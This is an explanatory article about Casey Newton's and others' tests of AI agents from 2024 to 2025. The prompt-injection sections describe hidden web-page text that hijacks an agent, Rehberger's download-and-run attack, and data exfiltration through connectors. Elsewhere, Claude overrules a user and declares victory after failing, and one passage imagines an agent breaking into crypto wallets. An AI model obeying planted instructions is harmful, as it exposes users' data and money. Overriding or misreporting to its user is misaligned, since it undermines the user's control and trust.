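# Casey Newton on AI agents, from computer use to ChatGPT Agent

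## Newton's way of testing, and Anthropic's computer use in October 2024

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task of several steps by acting, for example by clicking, typing or running code, instead of only answering a question. In October 2024, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released computer use, which made it the first large AI lab to offer the public an agent that operates an ordinary computer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with Operator in January 2025 and ChatGPT Agent that July, and by 2026 many companies offered agents. Casey Newton, a technology journalist in San Francisco, has tried several of these products and reported the results.

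Newton describes himself on his own site as the founder and editor of Platformer, a publication about technology and democracy. He started it in October 2020, after years as Silicon Valley editor of the news site The Verge, where he covered social networks, content moderation and moderators' working conditions. He and Kevin Roose of The New York Times hosted the podcast Hard Fork and later Machine Gods, which Newton announced in Platformer.

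Newton likes to test things on himself. When leaked court documents revealed how many TikTok videos it takes to hook a viewer, he tested the number for an episode of Hard Fork in October 2024. He tests agents by connecting them to his own accounts. This shows how a product handles a real person's errands, which a laboratory test may miss, but he tries only a few tasks, usually once. He has also praised AI. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, an interview with the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny, he called it "an incredible research assistant and podcast producer" and credited it with letting him make more podcasts. But when a colleague at Platformer built a bot to do Newton's job and showed it to him, it broke halfway through a story.

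The Cherny interview also carries a notice that Newton puts on his columns about AI: "My fiancé works at Anthropic." Readers have reason to discount his praise of Anthropic's products a little, and also his harsher verdicts on those of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. The tie doesn't make a verdict wrong, and a writer who knows that readers are watching for favouritism may lean the other way. Readers can look at what he saw the software do, which other people can check, and compare it with accounts by testers who have no such tie. The interview dates from 2026 and gives no start date for the job, so it doesn't establish whether the tie existed when computer use came out.

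### How an agent works a computer

Software developer Simon Willison gave one of the clearest accounts of how computer use works in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024), written on the day of the release. He asked Claude to go to his website and search for pelicans. In a task like this, a small program on the computer takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the request. The model replies with one command, such as a click at specific pixel coordinates. The program moves the mouse, clicks, and sends back a new screenshot. The model checks whether the click had the intended effect and picks the next action, and the loop continues until the model judges the task finished.

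Claude could now give the coordinates of a button in a screenshot. Earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could describe a screenshot but couldn't reliably locate the button. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains that the company trained Claude to count pixels, using a few simple programs such as a calculator and a text editor, and that the skill carried over to other software faster than its researchers had expected. Claude saw the screen as a series of screenshots, so it missed any notification that appeared and vanished between two of them. It also couldn't yet drag or zoom.

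All this is a roundabout way for one computer to get something from another. Programs normally exchange data without a screen, through an API, where one program sends a request in a fixed format and the other returns the answer as data. A blog with a search API could have answered the pelican question in one exchange. An agent working through the screen needs a new call to the model for each action, and each call has to include a picture of the screen. But because the agent can press buttons on a website, it can use the site of a small shop or a town hall even if it has no API, without anyone building a connection first.

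Axios' *Bots venture beyond the text box* (2024) predicted that at some point it would make more sense for the AI to skip the human interface and work "code-to-code". According to *Claude Code can now take over your computer to complete tasks* (2026), Anthropic's tools used the screen only when no direct connection to a service was available, and the company still warned that this took much longer and produced more errors.

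Those errors matter more in long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and a task takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed. If the steps are independent, the agent has about a 36% chance of finishing (0.95 to the 20th power). If it notices and repairs half of its errors, the success rate per step rises to 97.5% and the chance of finishing to about 60%. In practice, errors aren't independent, since a misunderstanding at step three can spoil everything after it.

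This is why a benchmark of whole tasks is more useful to a buyer than a test of single clicks. OSWorld gives agents tasks in real desktop and web applications and scores them by the share they complete. Anthropic reported a first score of 14.9% for Claude, while people generally score 70–75%. The benchmark measures competence on machines where nobody is trying to trick the agent, which isn't guaranteed on the open web.

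### Prompt injection

Suppose someone asks an agent for a museum's opening hours, and the museum's page has small print at the bottom instructing AI assistants to add that the café serves the best carrot cake in town. The agent gives the hours and praises the cake because it took text on the page as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It doesn't require breaking into anything, and the text can also be in an email or a file.

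The weakness exists because the user's request and the page's contents arrive in the same input, and the model has to work out from wording and context which parts to obey. It usually gets this right, but Anthropic warned in documentation quoted by Willison that Claude would sometimes follow commands found in web pages or images even when they conflicted with the user's instructions.

An agent can act on a planted instruction, whereas a chatbot would just give a bad answer. Willison soon updated his post to report that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had attacked computer use, needing only a web page with an instruction to download a file and launch it.

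How much harm such a trick does depends mostly on what the agent can reach. On an empty machine, the loss may be an hour's work. An agent with access to email can read private correspondence and write in its owner's name, and it may also get into other accounts, because so many websites send password resets by email. With stored passwords it can enter those accounts directly, and with a payment card it can spend the owner's money. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI’s next leap requires intimate access to your digital life* describes a warning from Peter Rong, a researcher at the University of California, Davis, and his co-authors that an agent could also leak private information its user had supplied for a legitimate task. According to the article, these problems are hard to fix because programmers can't adjust a machine-learning model to guarantee what it will do in every situation.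 In a Washington Post interview about agents, Willison (2025) called language models "inherently gullible".

Anthropic advised isolating Claude from sensitive data and from actions with serious consequences. That advice is sound, but following it rules out much of what people want an assistant to do, such as arranging a meeting, which requires access to their calendar. Anyone who tests agents on real accounts, as Newton does, accepts the risk that the advice is meant to remove.

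### What Anthropic released, and why so early

Anthropic released computer use on 22 October 2024, a date that the AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* also records. The feature was a public beta for developers, part of an upgraded model named Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was far from a consumer product, and users had to supply the computer for the model to control. Most people who wanted a quick look ran Anthropic's demonstration kit, which set up a small Linux machine inside a container, isolated from the rest of their files. Anthropic charged by use, and Axios reported that the newsletter writer Azeem Azhar spent $4 on a 15-minute business-research task, or $16 an hour. Ordinary subscribers had to wait for a version that worked on their own machines. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude can now control your Mac* describes a 2026 version for paying customers, on Macs only.

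Anthropic called the feature slow and often error-prone, and reported two mishaps from its own filming sessions. In one, Claude clicked on the wrong thing and stopped a long screen recording, losing all the footage. In the other, it left a coding demonstration to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

The company also worried about deliberate misuse, with a US presidential election two weeks away. It set up monitoring for election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites. Outside the company, Ftrain's *A Comforting Software Mess* imagined "a zillion AI bots" pasting AI-generated images into Instagram all day, and Axios predicted that attention would soon move from the limits of agents to spam, cybercrime, harassment and copyright infringement.

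Anthropic argued that releasing computer use early, while it was still unfinished, was the safer choice. In its view, computer use mainly lets a model apply skills it already has, so it adds little danger of its own, and the danger depends on the underlying model. Under the company's safety policy, this model was at AI Safety Level 2, below the levels that call for protection against catastrophic misuse. Later models would probably need that protection, so Anthropic thought it better to introduce computer use in a weak model and learn from what went wrong than to introduce it for the first time in a model that could do serious damage.

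Sherwood News' *Anthropic’s new Claude AI can control your computer* expressed more concern about this, pointing out that Anthropic was releasing the tool before it fully understood how people might misuse it. It also noted that Anthropic had kept the model off the internet during training for safety reasons, but allowed it online in the beta.

The argument works well for catastrophic risks, which depend on how capable the model is. It is less convincing for prompt injection, because a weak model that can read someone's email is already dangerous to that person and may even be easier to fool. Early users' protection therefore came from the walled-off machine and the small audience of developers, and would last only as long as those did. Commercial interest also favored an early release. Axios observed that the release had put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, and that both companies now seemed to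 believe the way to make AI safe was to get it in front of people quickly. Axios thought a race would make that harder to do carefully.

### The first tests

Three days after the release, Newton's podcast Hard Fork put out *The Elon-ction + Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen’s Suicide?* (2024), billed as covering Elon Musk's part in the presidential election and a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. The discussion of AI's dangers centred on what a chatbot might say to a vulnerable child, and the hosts and their guest talked about the safeguards that such products lacked. The following week's episode, *Billionaire Game Theory + We Are Not Ready for A.G.I* (2024), advertised segments on newspaper endorsements, OpenAI's readiness for more powerful AI, and election betting. Neither description mentions computer use or a test of it by Newton, so the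 evidence on how well the first version worked has to come from other people.

Willison's results were mixed. Claude completed the pelican search on the first try, compiled and ran small programs, installed video software that the machine lacked, and ran queries on his blog's database. It then filled a Sudoku grid with wrong numbers. Most of his successes were short tasks where it was clear whether they had worked. Ftrain followed the same quickstart and reported "amazing news: It doesn't work yet", then conceded that it "kind of works".

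Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, tested computer use for longer. Anthropic gave him access about a week early, along with a remote desktop and some tips, so he wasn't entirely independent either. In One Useful Thing's *When you give a Claude a mouse*, he describes asking for a spreadsheet containing a high-school lesson plan on *The Great Gatsby*, with links to the national teaching standards. While he was away from his computer, Claude downloaded the book, looked up existing lesson plans, filled in a draft, found the standards and revised the sheet. Mollick saw no obvious mistakes in the result but said there might be some.

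Mollick's other main test was a browser game about making paperclips. Claude understood the rules at once, planned dozens of moves ahead, and dropped an assumption when the game proved it wrong. It experimented with a higher price but judged the result by demand rather than revenue, so it kept the price too low. When Mollick told it to charge more, it complied, then repeated the miscalculation and overruled him. He had to correct it several more times before it stopped making the mistake. By the time the remote desktop crashed, Claude had made more than 100 moves without asking him any questions. On a second attempt it avoided the pricing mistake, but the desktop crashed again, and after trying various repairs Claude gave up and declared victory.

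The calculation with 20 independent steps doesn't capture this kind of failure. Claude recovered from most of its small slips, but it failed because it kept acting on one wrong idea about prices. Anthropic gave Mollick a tip for a related weakness, which was that the model sometimes assumed an action had worked without looking. It suggested that users tell the model to take a screenshot after every step and check the outcome. These checks take more time and money. They catch missed clicks but would not have caught the pricing error, since every click did what Claude meant it to do.

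Mollick also found shopping on Amazon with Claude frustrating, because it did simple, generic research that didn't match his taste. Its stock recommendations relied on surface-level indicators such as price-earnings ratios. He wouldn't have delegated either job. He found the agent hard to steer, since it didn't always check in with him while it worked. But he thought it was probably already good enough for routine reports that draw on several websites, and he was increasingly convinced that agents would be "a very big deal indeed".

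## The Operator test of January 2025

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025, three months after Anthropic released computer use. Like Claude, it worked from screenshots and responded with clicks and typing, but it controlled only a web browser, which OpenAI supplied. Anyone in the United States could try it by paying $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro. Newton and Roose paid for it and each spent a couple of days testing it for the Hard Fork episode *DeepSeek DeepDive + Hands-On With Operator + Hot Mess Express!* (2025), released on 31 January.

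Both hosts had conflicts of interest. Newton told listeners that he was in love with a man who worked at Anthropic, so the tie he discloses in his 2026 columns already existed. Roose's employer, The New York Times, was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright.

### What OpenAI launched

Operator's browser ran on OpenAI's servers and appeared as a window inside the chat page. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), users could watch Operator work, take over at any point, or run several tasks at once in separate conversations. Its model, Computer-Using Agent, combined GPT-4o's ability to read images with reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for succeeding.

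The remote browser had none of the user's bookmarks, passwords or payment cards at first, so people had to step in fairly often. Operator handed over control for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. OpenAI promised to take no screenshots while the user typed these in. Operator was meant to ask for approval before placing an order or sending an email. It declined banking transactions and high-stakes decisions such as judging a job application, and it required the user to supervise closely on email and financial sites. OpenAI called the product a research preview and acknowledged that it had trouble with slideshows and calendars. Six months later the company merged it into ChatGPT Agent.

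Operator also couldn't open some websites, including Reddit and YouTube. Roose wanted links to his New York Times articles on his personal site, but Operator couldn't open the newspaper's pages either, and it wouldn't buy a domain name from GoDaddy.

### London, Des Moines and a domain name

Newton told listeners about one good result and one bad one, both from tasks that OpenAI's product had suggested. For the good one, he asked Operator for walking tours in London. It opened TripAdvisor, searched, read the listings and presented what it found within a couple of minutes. Newton admitted that he could have found the same thing with Google, probably faster, and that he had no trip planned. But he was impressed by watching a computer use itself, which he compared to riding in a self-driving car.

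The test that went badly was a grocery order on Instacart. Newton expected it to go well, since Instacart was a launch partner and its chief executive, Fidji Simo, sat on OpenAI's board. When he asked for help buying groceries, Operator opened the site and began searching for milk in Des Moines, Iowa, although Newton lives in San Francisco. His best guess was that Instacart looks for shops near the computer visiting the site, which in this case was a server in Iowa.

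Newton then tried to choose a shop in San Francisco, but Operator entered the shop's address as the delivery address. It couldn't fix the mistake without him, so he had to take over the browser, log in to his account and pick the shop himself. By then the job had taken at least ten times as long as doing it by hand. He didn't say whether any groceries arrived. In OpenAI's launch post, Instacart's chief product officer says that Operator makes ordering groceries "incredibly easy".

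Newton's request was vague, with no shopping list and no address. But a person given the same request would have asked where he lived, and Instacart prompts new customers for their address. Operator had approval steps for purchases, yet it went ahead without the address, which it needed at the start.

Roose gave Operator a harder job and had better luck. He asked it to research domain names for a project, buy the best one under $50, open a hosting account and connect the two. At first it kept stopping to ask questions, such as whether he wanted a .com or a .net, and he compared it to a new and very insecure intern. He told it to interrupt him only if it couldn't get any further, then went for a snack and coffee. When he came back, most of the work was done. He still had to type in his card number and address and choose a hosting plan, but he estimated that Operator had done 90% of the work.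 He thought the whole job would have taken him half an hour to do himself.

Operator did better with Roose's web server than with Newton's groceries. The domain purchase depended very little on Roose's private life, since many names would have done, the price limit was clear, and he had given Operator permission to guess. Groceries depend on where someone lives, which shop they like and what is already in the fridge. Roose could also leave the room while Operator worked, which made its slowness tolerable. Newton had to stay and correct it, so he lost all the time it took.

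Roose's smaller experiments had mixed results. He had Operator send lunch for two to a colleague, and it chose two tacos from a restaurant that serves small ones. When he asked whether that was enough food, it agreed that it should order more. It refused to play online poker for him, but it filled in online surveys and earned $1.20 in about 45 minutes. At that rate, it would need 125 hours to earn the price of a month's subscription.

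Other testers had similar experiences. Futurism's *Then what's the point?* describes a Bloomberg test in which Operator got ice cream delivered, with some guidance and permission from the reporter, but often botched the details of a schedule in a spreadsheet. In a test published by the NZ Herald, Operator reported a suspiciously cheap Comcast internet plan. It had missed the minus sign on the biggest number on the page, which was the saving compared with the journalist's current plan. When the journalist asked for the full price with taxes and fees, Operator got it right. It also found in the fine print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period, which made the offer a bad deal.

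Roose concluded that parts of Operator were "pretty janky" and that most people wouldn't get much value from it. Newton called it a tech demo and said it was pretty bad at a lot of tasks, but he said he would gladly pay $200 a month for a virtual research assistant that could gather and organise the background for a column. Five months later, the journalist Timothy B. Lee tried several computer-use agents for his newsletter, Understanding AI. In *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end*, Lee (2025) ranked Operator first but added that this was "not saying much."

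### "A browser" and "your browser"

Having to log in repeatedly led Newton to distinguish between an agent that uses a browser and an agent that uses *your* browser. The second kind is already signed in to your accounts and has your payment details, so it can work much faster and with far less help. It also brings many more privacy and security risks. Newton saw a large gap between the two and wasn't sure how anyone would close it, but he was confident that people wouldn't keep opening virtual browsers and entering all their logins and card numbers.

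The distinction explains much of what went wrong with the groceries. His own browser would have had his address, and his Instacart account would have had his shop. It also explains why the mistake did no harm, since Operator couldn't spend anything until he stepped in.

The remote browser was a weaker barrier than it sounds, because once a user had logged in to a site through it, the agent was working inside that account. OpenAI offered a button for logging out of all sites at once, which suggests that logins could accumulate. A user who wanted fewer interruptions would have reason to stay logged in, and the remote browser would gradually gain access to nearly as many accounts as the user's own browser.

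OpenAI listed several defences against prompt injection. It had designed Operator to detect and ignore planted instructions. A second model monitored for suspicious behaviour and could pause the task. The company also used automated and human review to look for new kinds of attack so that it could update its safeguards. The approval steps also gave the user a chance to catch a strange order or email before it went out.

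These layers make an attack harder but don't rule one out. Willison (2025) highlighted a passage in which OpenAI said it expected adversaries to craft new injections. The company explained that many of its defences relied on machine-learning models, and that making such models robust against attack was still an open research problem. Approval steps also leave a gap, because they cover only actions that Operator recognises as significant, and an agent can give away private information just by typing it into an ordinary form. If an agent misses a minus sign on an honest page, its owner also has little reason to trust it to read a deceptive page correctly.

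Close supervision protects users better, but they have to watch the agent, and the hosts said part of Operator's appeal was that people could leave it to work while they did something else. OpenAI chose safety over convenience on email and financial sites. By September 2026, Newton was trying agents that requested access to email and financial accounts. In *OpenAI connects the Dots* (2026), he wrote that giving an agent one's messages, email and banking information requires "a massive amount of trust in a platform", and that it was reasonable to wait or not use one at all.

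The episode also touched on a larger danger, which arises when a model chooses its own means to an end. One of the hosts, apparently Roose (the transcript doesn't label its speakers), imagined a malicious user telling a later, much more capable version to make money, and the agent deciding that the best way is to break into people's cryptocurrency wallets. Nobody suggested that Operator could already do this.

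### Checking Newton's forecast

Newton didn't want to judge agents only by his milk order, so he also cited OSWorld, a benchmark of real computer tasks. Anthropic had reported a score of 14.9% in October 2024, and OpenAI reported 38.1% three months later. Newton called 38.1% a failing grade on basically any test, but said that if the score kept improving at the same rate for another three to six months, a computer would be very good at using itself. Roose found this plausible.

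The gain was 23.2 percentage points in three months. At that rate, the score would reach about 61% in April 2025 and 85% in July. But Anthropic had also reported 22% for Claude when it allowed the model more steps. Measured from that score, the gain is 16.1 points, and the same projection gives only 54% in April and 70% in July. Both projections compare models from two different companies, and some of the gap between them may have existed in October, before OpenAI had published anything. In that case, the true pace was slower than both figures suggest.

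Later performance is a little hard to measure because the benchmark changed. In July 2025 its maintainers released a rebuilt version, OSWorld-Verified, which fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks, according to gentic.news. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* reproduces the official results, which start that month, so the best available guide to performance in April is a July test of models that were already out in the spring.

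| Date | Straight-line projection | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | – | 38.1% (Operator's model, original version); 31.3% (same model, Verified) |
| April 2025 | 54–61% | 35.8% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February model tested in July) |
| July 2025 | 70–85% | 56.0% (best on Verified) |
| December 2025 | – | 72.6% (best on Verified) |
| July 2026 | – | 90.2% (best on Verified) |

Progress was fast, but slower than Newton's condition required. The best score passed 70% in December 2025 and 85% in July 2026, about eleven and eighteen months after the podcast instead of six. The December result matched the score of ordinary people, which gentic.news gives as 72.4%.

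The change of version explains only part of the shortfall. Operator's model scored about seven points lower when testers ran it on the new version. From that lower score of 31.3%, the best result rose 24.7 points in the six months to July. Newton's pace would have added 46 points, and the slower pace 32.

Even the 56.0% score somewhat overstates what the models could do on their own. It came from Agent S2.5, a system from the company Simular that wraps extra software around OpenAI's o3 model. Without that software, o3 scored 23.0%. The best result that July for a model without such help was 43.9%, by Claude 4 Sonnet. A good deal of the progress therefore came from people who built products around the models, which someone extrapolating from two model launches could easily have missed.

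A July 2025 review of Operator's successor fits the lower numbers. Lee (2025), in *ChatGPT Agent*, found it much better than Operator, which had come out about six months earlier, but still wouldn't rely on it for important tasks.

By 2026 the old benchmark had become too easy to distinguish the best systems, and a new one introduced longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that an average task takes an agent more than 250 steps, up from fewer than 30, and that most tasks involve moving information between at least two applications. The new benchmark has 108 tasks, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) puts the median time for a human to complete one at about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to fill in an application for a US student visa.

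The scoring has changed as well. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the score usually reported is the share of checkpoints the agent reaches. An agent can therefore score well on a visa application that it fills in mostly correctly but with some errors. On the leaderboard kept by Steel.dev, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest score, at 77.9%, but it completed only 41.7% of tasks in full, and Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading for that run. The next best rate of full completion is 32.0%, by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. None of these figures can be compared directly with Newton's 38.1%.

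Speed has improved more clearly. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives a score of 72.6% of checkpoints on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, in a simulation of response times. That time is less than half the human median, though OpenAI used only part of the task set. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's claim that the model fills out forms and moves between web pages "often at superhuman speed". In January 2025, Newton had waited ten times as long as he would have needed himself. He was right about the direction, and computers did become very good at using themselves for short tasks, about a year later than he had suggested.

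### Would websites put up with agents?

Roose doubted browser agents for a different reason, which better models wouldn't remove. He didn't think the internet would "sit still and allow this to happen", and expected publishers and online shops to fight back. A news site sets its advertising prices on the assumption that people see the advertisements. If 10, 20 or 30% of its visitors turn out to be software, advertisers are paying for human views they don't get.

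His own test supplied a small example. The companies behind those online surveys were paying for human opinions, and for $1.20 they got Operator's.

Newton asked whether the problem would remain if agents themselves responded to advertising. For example, Operator might go to the delivery service DoorDash to buy dinner, see an advertisement for McDonald's and ask Roose whether he would like that instead. The advertiser would then still have reached its customer. Roose thought Newton was joking but took the idea seriously. He predicted that shops would put messages for agents on their pages, and that restaurants might take names such as "Operator Pick Me". Newton thought it was reasonable to expect a backlash from websites.

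Newton's answer works best for shops. A delivery service earns money when an order goes through, whether a person or an agent places it, and OpenAI's launch partners were mostly businesses like this, including DoorDash, Instacart, OpenTable, StubHub and Uber. A newspaper needs people to read its pages, because an agent that extracts facts from an article won't buy what is advertised beside it. The sites that Roose couldn't reach fit this division fairly well, since The New York Times, Reddit and YouTube all depend on human attention. GoDaddy is an exception, because it turned away a customer who was ready to pay.

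Making agents open to advertising also conflicts with making them safe. Like a prompt injection, an advertisement that changes what an agent buys is text on a web page that alters the agent's behaviour. A price cut is useful information, while a hidden line telling the agent to order the expensive burger is an attack, and plenty of marketing would fall somewhere in between. The better OpenAI's defences work, the less an agent is worth to advertisers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted at launch that OpenAI would create a list of approved sites where users could trust the interaction. That would help with security, but it would also give OpenAI a say in which shops get the agents' business.

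By 2026 Newton expected advertising to reach agents in another way. Meta planned to fund Muse, its free agent, by taking a cut of transactions, and Newton expected that a team at Meta would work to increase the number of transactions, probably with ads. He said he would rather pay $100 a month than face "a thicket of suggested purchases" whenever he wanted to check on a work project. In his DoorDash example, the restaurant had to influence the agent, but a company that earns a commission on every sale already has a reason to make its agent suggest the burger.

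## From Manus to ChatGPT Agent in 2025

In early March 2025, five weeks after Newton told listeners about his grocery order, a Chinese startup released a preview of an agent called Manus. The company said Manus could screen résumés, plan trips and analyse stocks from basic instructions. It also claimed that Manus in some respects beat Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes long reports. Fortune (2025) quoted Yichao Ji, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, calling Manus "truly autonomous". The newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk reported that the startup, Monica, was founded only in 2022, and that Manus had gone viral over a weekend after a launch video in English.

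In Platformer's *Manus of the hour*, Newton called the excitement over Manus a "hype cycle" and considered what it showed about competition in agents. Operator was less than two months old and still unreliable, so a small company could look like a serious rival to OpenAI. But a polished video is weak evidence that an agent works. Operator had also looked good in its launch material, and a week later it searched for Newton's milk in Iowa.

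ChinaTalk's guests discussed why large AI labs struggle to build appealing consumer products, and whether legal liability and a lack of trust would slow the adoption of agents. Being "truly autonomous", as Ji put it, is both a selling point and a reason for that distrust, because an agent that never stops for approval saves its owner more time but gives them no chance to block a bad purchase. When OpenAI released its next agent in July, it instead promised users that "you're always in control".

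### How ChatGPT Agent worked

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which combined Operator and Deep Research, on 17 July 2025. Operator could click and type but was poor at long analysis, while Deep Research could digest a great deal of text but couldn't press a button on a website or read anything behind a login. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) said that many of the requests people had given Operator were better suited to Deep Research. Newton's search for London walking tours was one such request, and he had said he would gladly pay for a research assistant.

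The new agent ran on a virtual computer and could choose among several tools. Its visual browser used websites through their graphical interface, as Operator had. Its text browser retrieved only the text of a page, which made long documents quicker to read. The agent could also run code in a terminal and use APIs, including "connectors" to a user's accounts, such as Gmail or GitHub.

One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a briefing on upcoming client meetings based on recent news. The agent could get the meetings from the calendar through a connector, read about each client in the text browser, and use the terminal to turn its notes into slides. If a client's site worked only with menus and buttons, the agent could switch to the visual browser. All the tools ran on the same virtual computer, so the agent could download a file with one tool and use it in another. The user could interrupt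 with new instructions without losing the work so far. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, an interview with three members of the team that built the agent, describes tasks lasting up to an hour.

Connectors also partly closed the gap Newton had seen between "a browser" and "your browser", since the agent could now read a person's email or calendar without a fresh login each time. But connectors were read-only, so the user still had to log in to the site through the remote browser before the agent could send or change anything.

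OpenAI offered the agent to Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, and to Pro subscribers. Plus came with 40 messages a month and Pro with 400.

In the benchmark results OpenAI published, the agent scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, which was 17.4 points higher than Deep Research. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, it scored 41.6%, or 44.4% when it tried each question up to eight times and submitted the answer it was most confident about. It scored 27.4% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although OpenAI had exclusive access to 237 of the 290 private questions in the set. In OpenAI's own test of professional work, experts judged the agent's output at least as good as a person's in about half of the cases.

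The spreadsheet results are more relevant to everyday office work. When the agent could edit files directly, it scored 45.5% on SpreadsheetBench, a test built from real spreadsheets. Microsoft's Copilot in Excel scored 20.0%, and people scored 71.3%.

In OpenAI's demonstrations, someone said that the agent "got 98% of the numbers right", and the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2025) wondered whether that was good or a deal-killer. In a financial model with 200 figures, 98% accuracy leaves four wrong, and the owner doesn't know which four, so someone has to check all 200. The agent saves time only if checking is much faster than doing the work, which may be true of a list of restaurants but is often false of a budget.

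### OpenAI's warnings

OpenAI told users that ChatGPT Agent carried more risk overall than Operator, even with stronger safeguards, because it had more tools and would reach more people. In OpenAI's example of prompt injection, invisible text on a web page makes the agent send private data from a connector to the attacker, or do something harmful on a site where the user has logged in.

The company kept and strengthened Operator's defences, including the monitoring for attacks and the approval steps. It also advised people to turn off connectors a task didn't need.

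That advice probably helps most, because it works even if the trick succeeds. A connector that can only read email is still a risk when the agent can also use a browser to pass on what it reads. The client briefing requires the same two abilities, reading private information and visiting unfamiliar websites. OpenAI couldn't remove either without making the product much less useful.

For the launch, OpenAI also treated the model as having High biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that this model could, but it activated the safeguards anyway. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, including requests for knowledge that also has legitimate uses, and used automated monitors to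 check the model's reasoning and output at all times. Outside biosecurity experts helped test these measures.

Nine months earlier, Anthropic had argued for introducing computer use in a weak model, before models needed protection against catastrophic misuse. OpenAI was now selling an agent built on a model that it thought might need that protection. OpenAI deserves credit for adding safeguards before it had proof that the model needed them. But these safeguards protect the public from malicious users and do little for an honest user whose agent leaks an email.

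### What reviewers got from it

Newton doesn't appear to have published a test of ChatGPT Agent, though other journalists did. His Platformer columns that summer covered other subjects, such as online age checks and AI companions. On Hard Fork in August, he and Roose interviewed Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, about browsers.

The Verge, Newton's former employer, paid $200 for a month of Pro because high demand had delayed the cheaper plans. Its reporter chose one of the product's suggested tasks, finding a vintage Japanese-style lamp on Etsy for under $200. The Verge called the agent a step forward but found it sluggish, glitchy and not always reliable.

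A writer at the Apple news site MacStories had a much better experience. In *Some Early Tests and Notes on ChatGPT Agent*, he describes asking the agent to go through old issues of the site's newsletter and suggest follow-ups to stories he had probably forgotten. He logged in to his account in the remote browser, and the agent opened one issue after another, searched each page for his name, and checked whether each match was in an article he had written. This took three one-hour sessions, and he called the output "outstanding".

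The newsletter task suited the agent for much the same reasons that the domain name had suited Operator. If the agent had missed an article, Newton would have lost only one story idea. Its three hours of clicking produced an impressive result but were a roundabout way to do the job. Newton pointed out that an ordinary model could have worked from the newsletter's RSS feed, a machine-readable list of its articles.

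Lee's doubts about relying on the agent for important tasks were closer to The Verge's verdict, and the newsletter search hardly tested those doubts. Lee had favourably reviewed Deep Research, one of the two tools combined in the agent, but still found the agent "not very useful".

### Apps inside ChatGPT

On 6 October 2025, at its developer day in San Francisco, OpenAI announced that companies could now build apps that ran inside ChatGPT, giving it another way to complete tasks. An OpenAI engineer showed ChatGPT searching for homes in Pittsburgh through the property site Zillow and using the design service Canva to make a poster, then turn it into a slide deck.

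Such an app connects ChatGPT directly to the service, so it doesn't have to work through the website as Operator did with Newton's groceries. The company also agrees to take part, which answers Roose's worry that websites would fight back, at least for businesses that want the orders. Uber, DoorDash and OpenTable, all launch partners of Operator, planned to add apps within weeks. Others held back, including Airbnb. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, is an ally of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but said that ChatGPT wasn't ready for an Airbnb integration.

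Newton, who attended the event, compared the plan with Facebook's in 2007. In Platformer's *OpenAI’s platform play*, he recalled how Facebook introduced the "social graph", its map of users' friends, interests and preferences, and invited other companies to build apps on it. The apps kept people on Facebook, and the company later took 30% of what they spent in games such as FarmVille. Newton thought ChatGPT, with more than 800 million weekly users, could similarly become the web's new default homepage and reduce many of the web's biggest businesses to its suppliers. He believed OpenAI's executives when they said apps would make ChatGPT more useful, but he thought the apps would also make OpenAI much more powerful.

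Newton based his warning on the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Facebook's rules had allowed an app to collect a great deal of data about a user and that user's friends after a single click from the user. Through a quiz app, information on 87 million people reached the firm, which worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Newton thought much of the panic about manipulated voters was overwrought but the fears about privacy were justified.

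Newton acknowledged that ChatGPT, unlike Facebook, has no network of friends, so a person who connects an app probably won't expose everyone they know. But many users have told ChatGPT things they would never have posted on Facebook. Newton wrote that leaky permissions "could prove disastrous for users and the company". He argued that one real privacy disaster had ended Facebook's ambitions as a platform, and he couldn't imagine it would take much more to end OpenAI's.

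The dates don't quite support that last step. By Newton's own account, Facebook had forced developers onto a much more restrictive system by 2015, before the scandal broke in 2018. The history still supports a warning about permissions, and perhaps a stronger one, because tightening the rules couldn't bring back data that had already left Facebook, and the harm to the company's reputation came years after the mistake.

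OpenAI's executives promised to share only what developers needed, but Newton said they "essentially hand-waved through the details". In the Hard Fork episode *ChatGPT’s Platform Play + a Trillion-Dollar GPU Empire + the Queen of Slop* (2025), the hosts pointed out that the screen for connecting an app warned users that the developer might receive their data, including ChatGPT's memories of them. They thought declining was rational for anyone who cared about privacy.

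Unlike prompt injection, this risk doesn't require an attacker. A user can approve a connection to a legitimate company, and the company can receive more information than the task requires, even if the agent resists every planted instruction.

Newton also asked the executives whether money would distort ChatGPT's choices, since OpenAI could auction the best placement. Altman replied that taking payment to recommend something other than the best option would quickly destroy users' trust. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said there was "a lot of nuance". Newton observed that putting users first is easy until the revenue comes in.

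### ChatGPT Atlas

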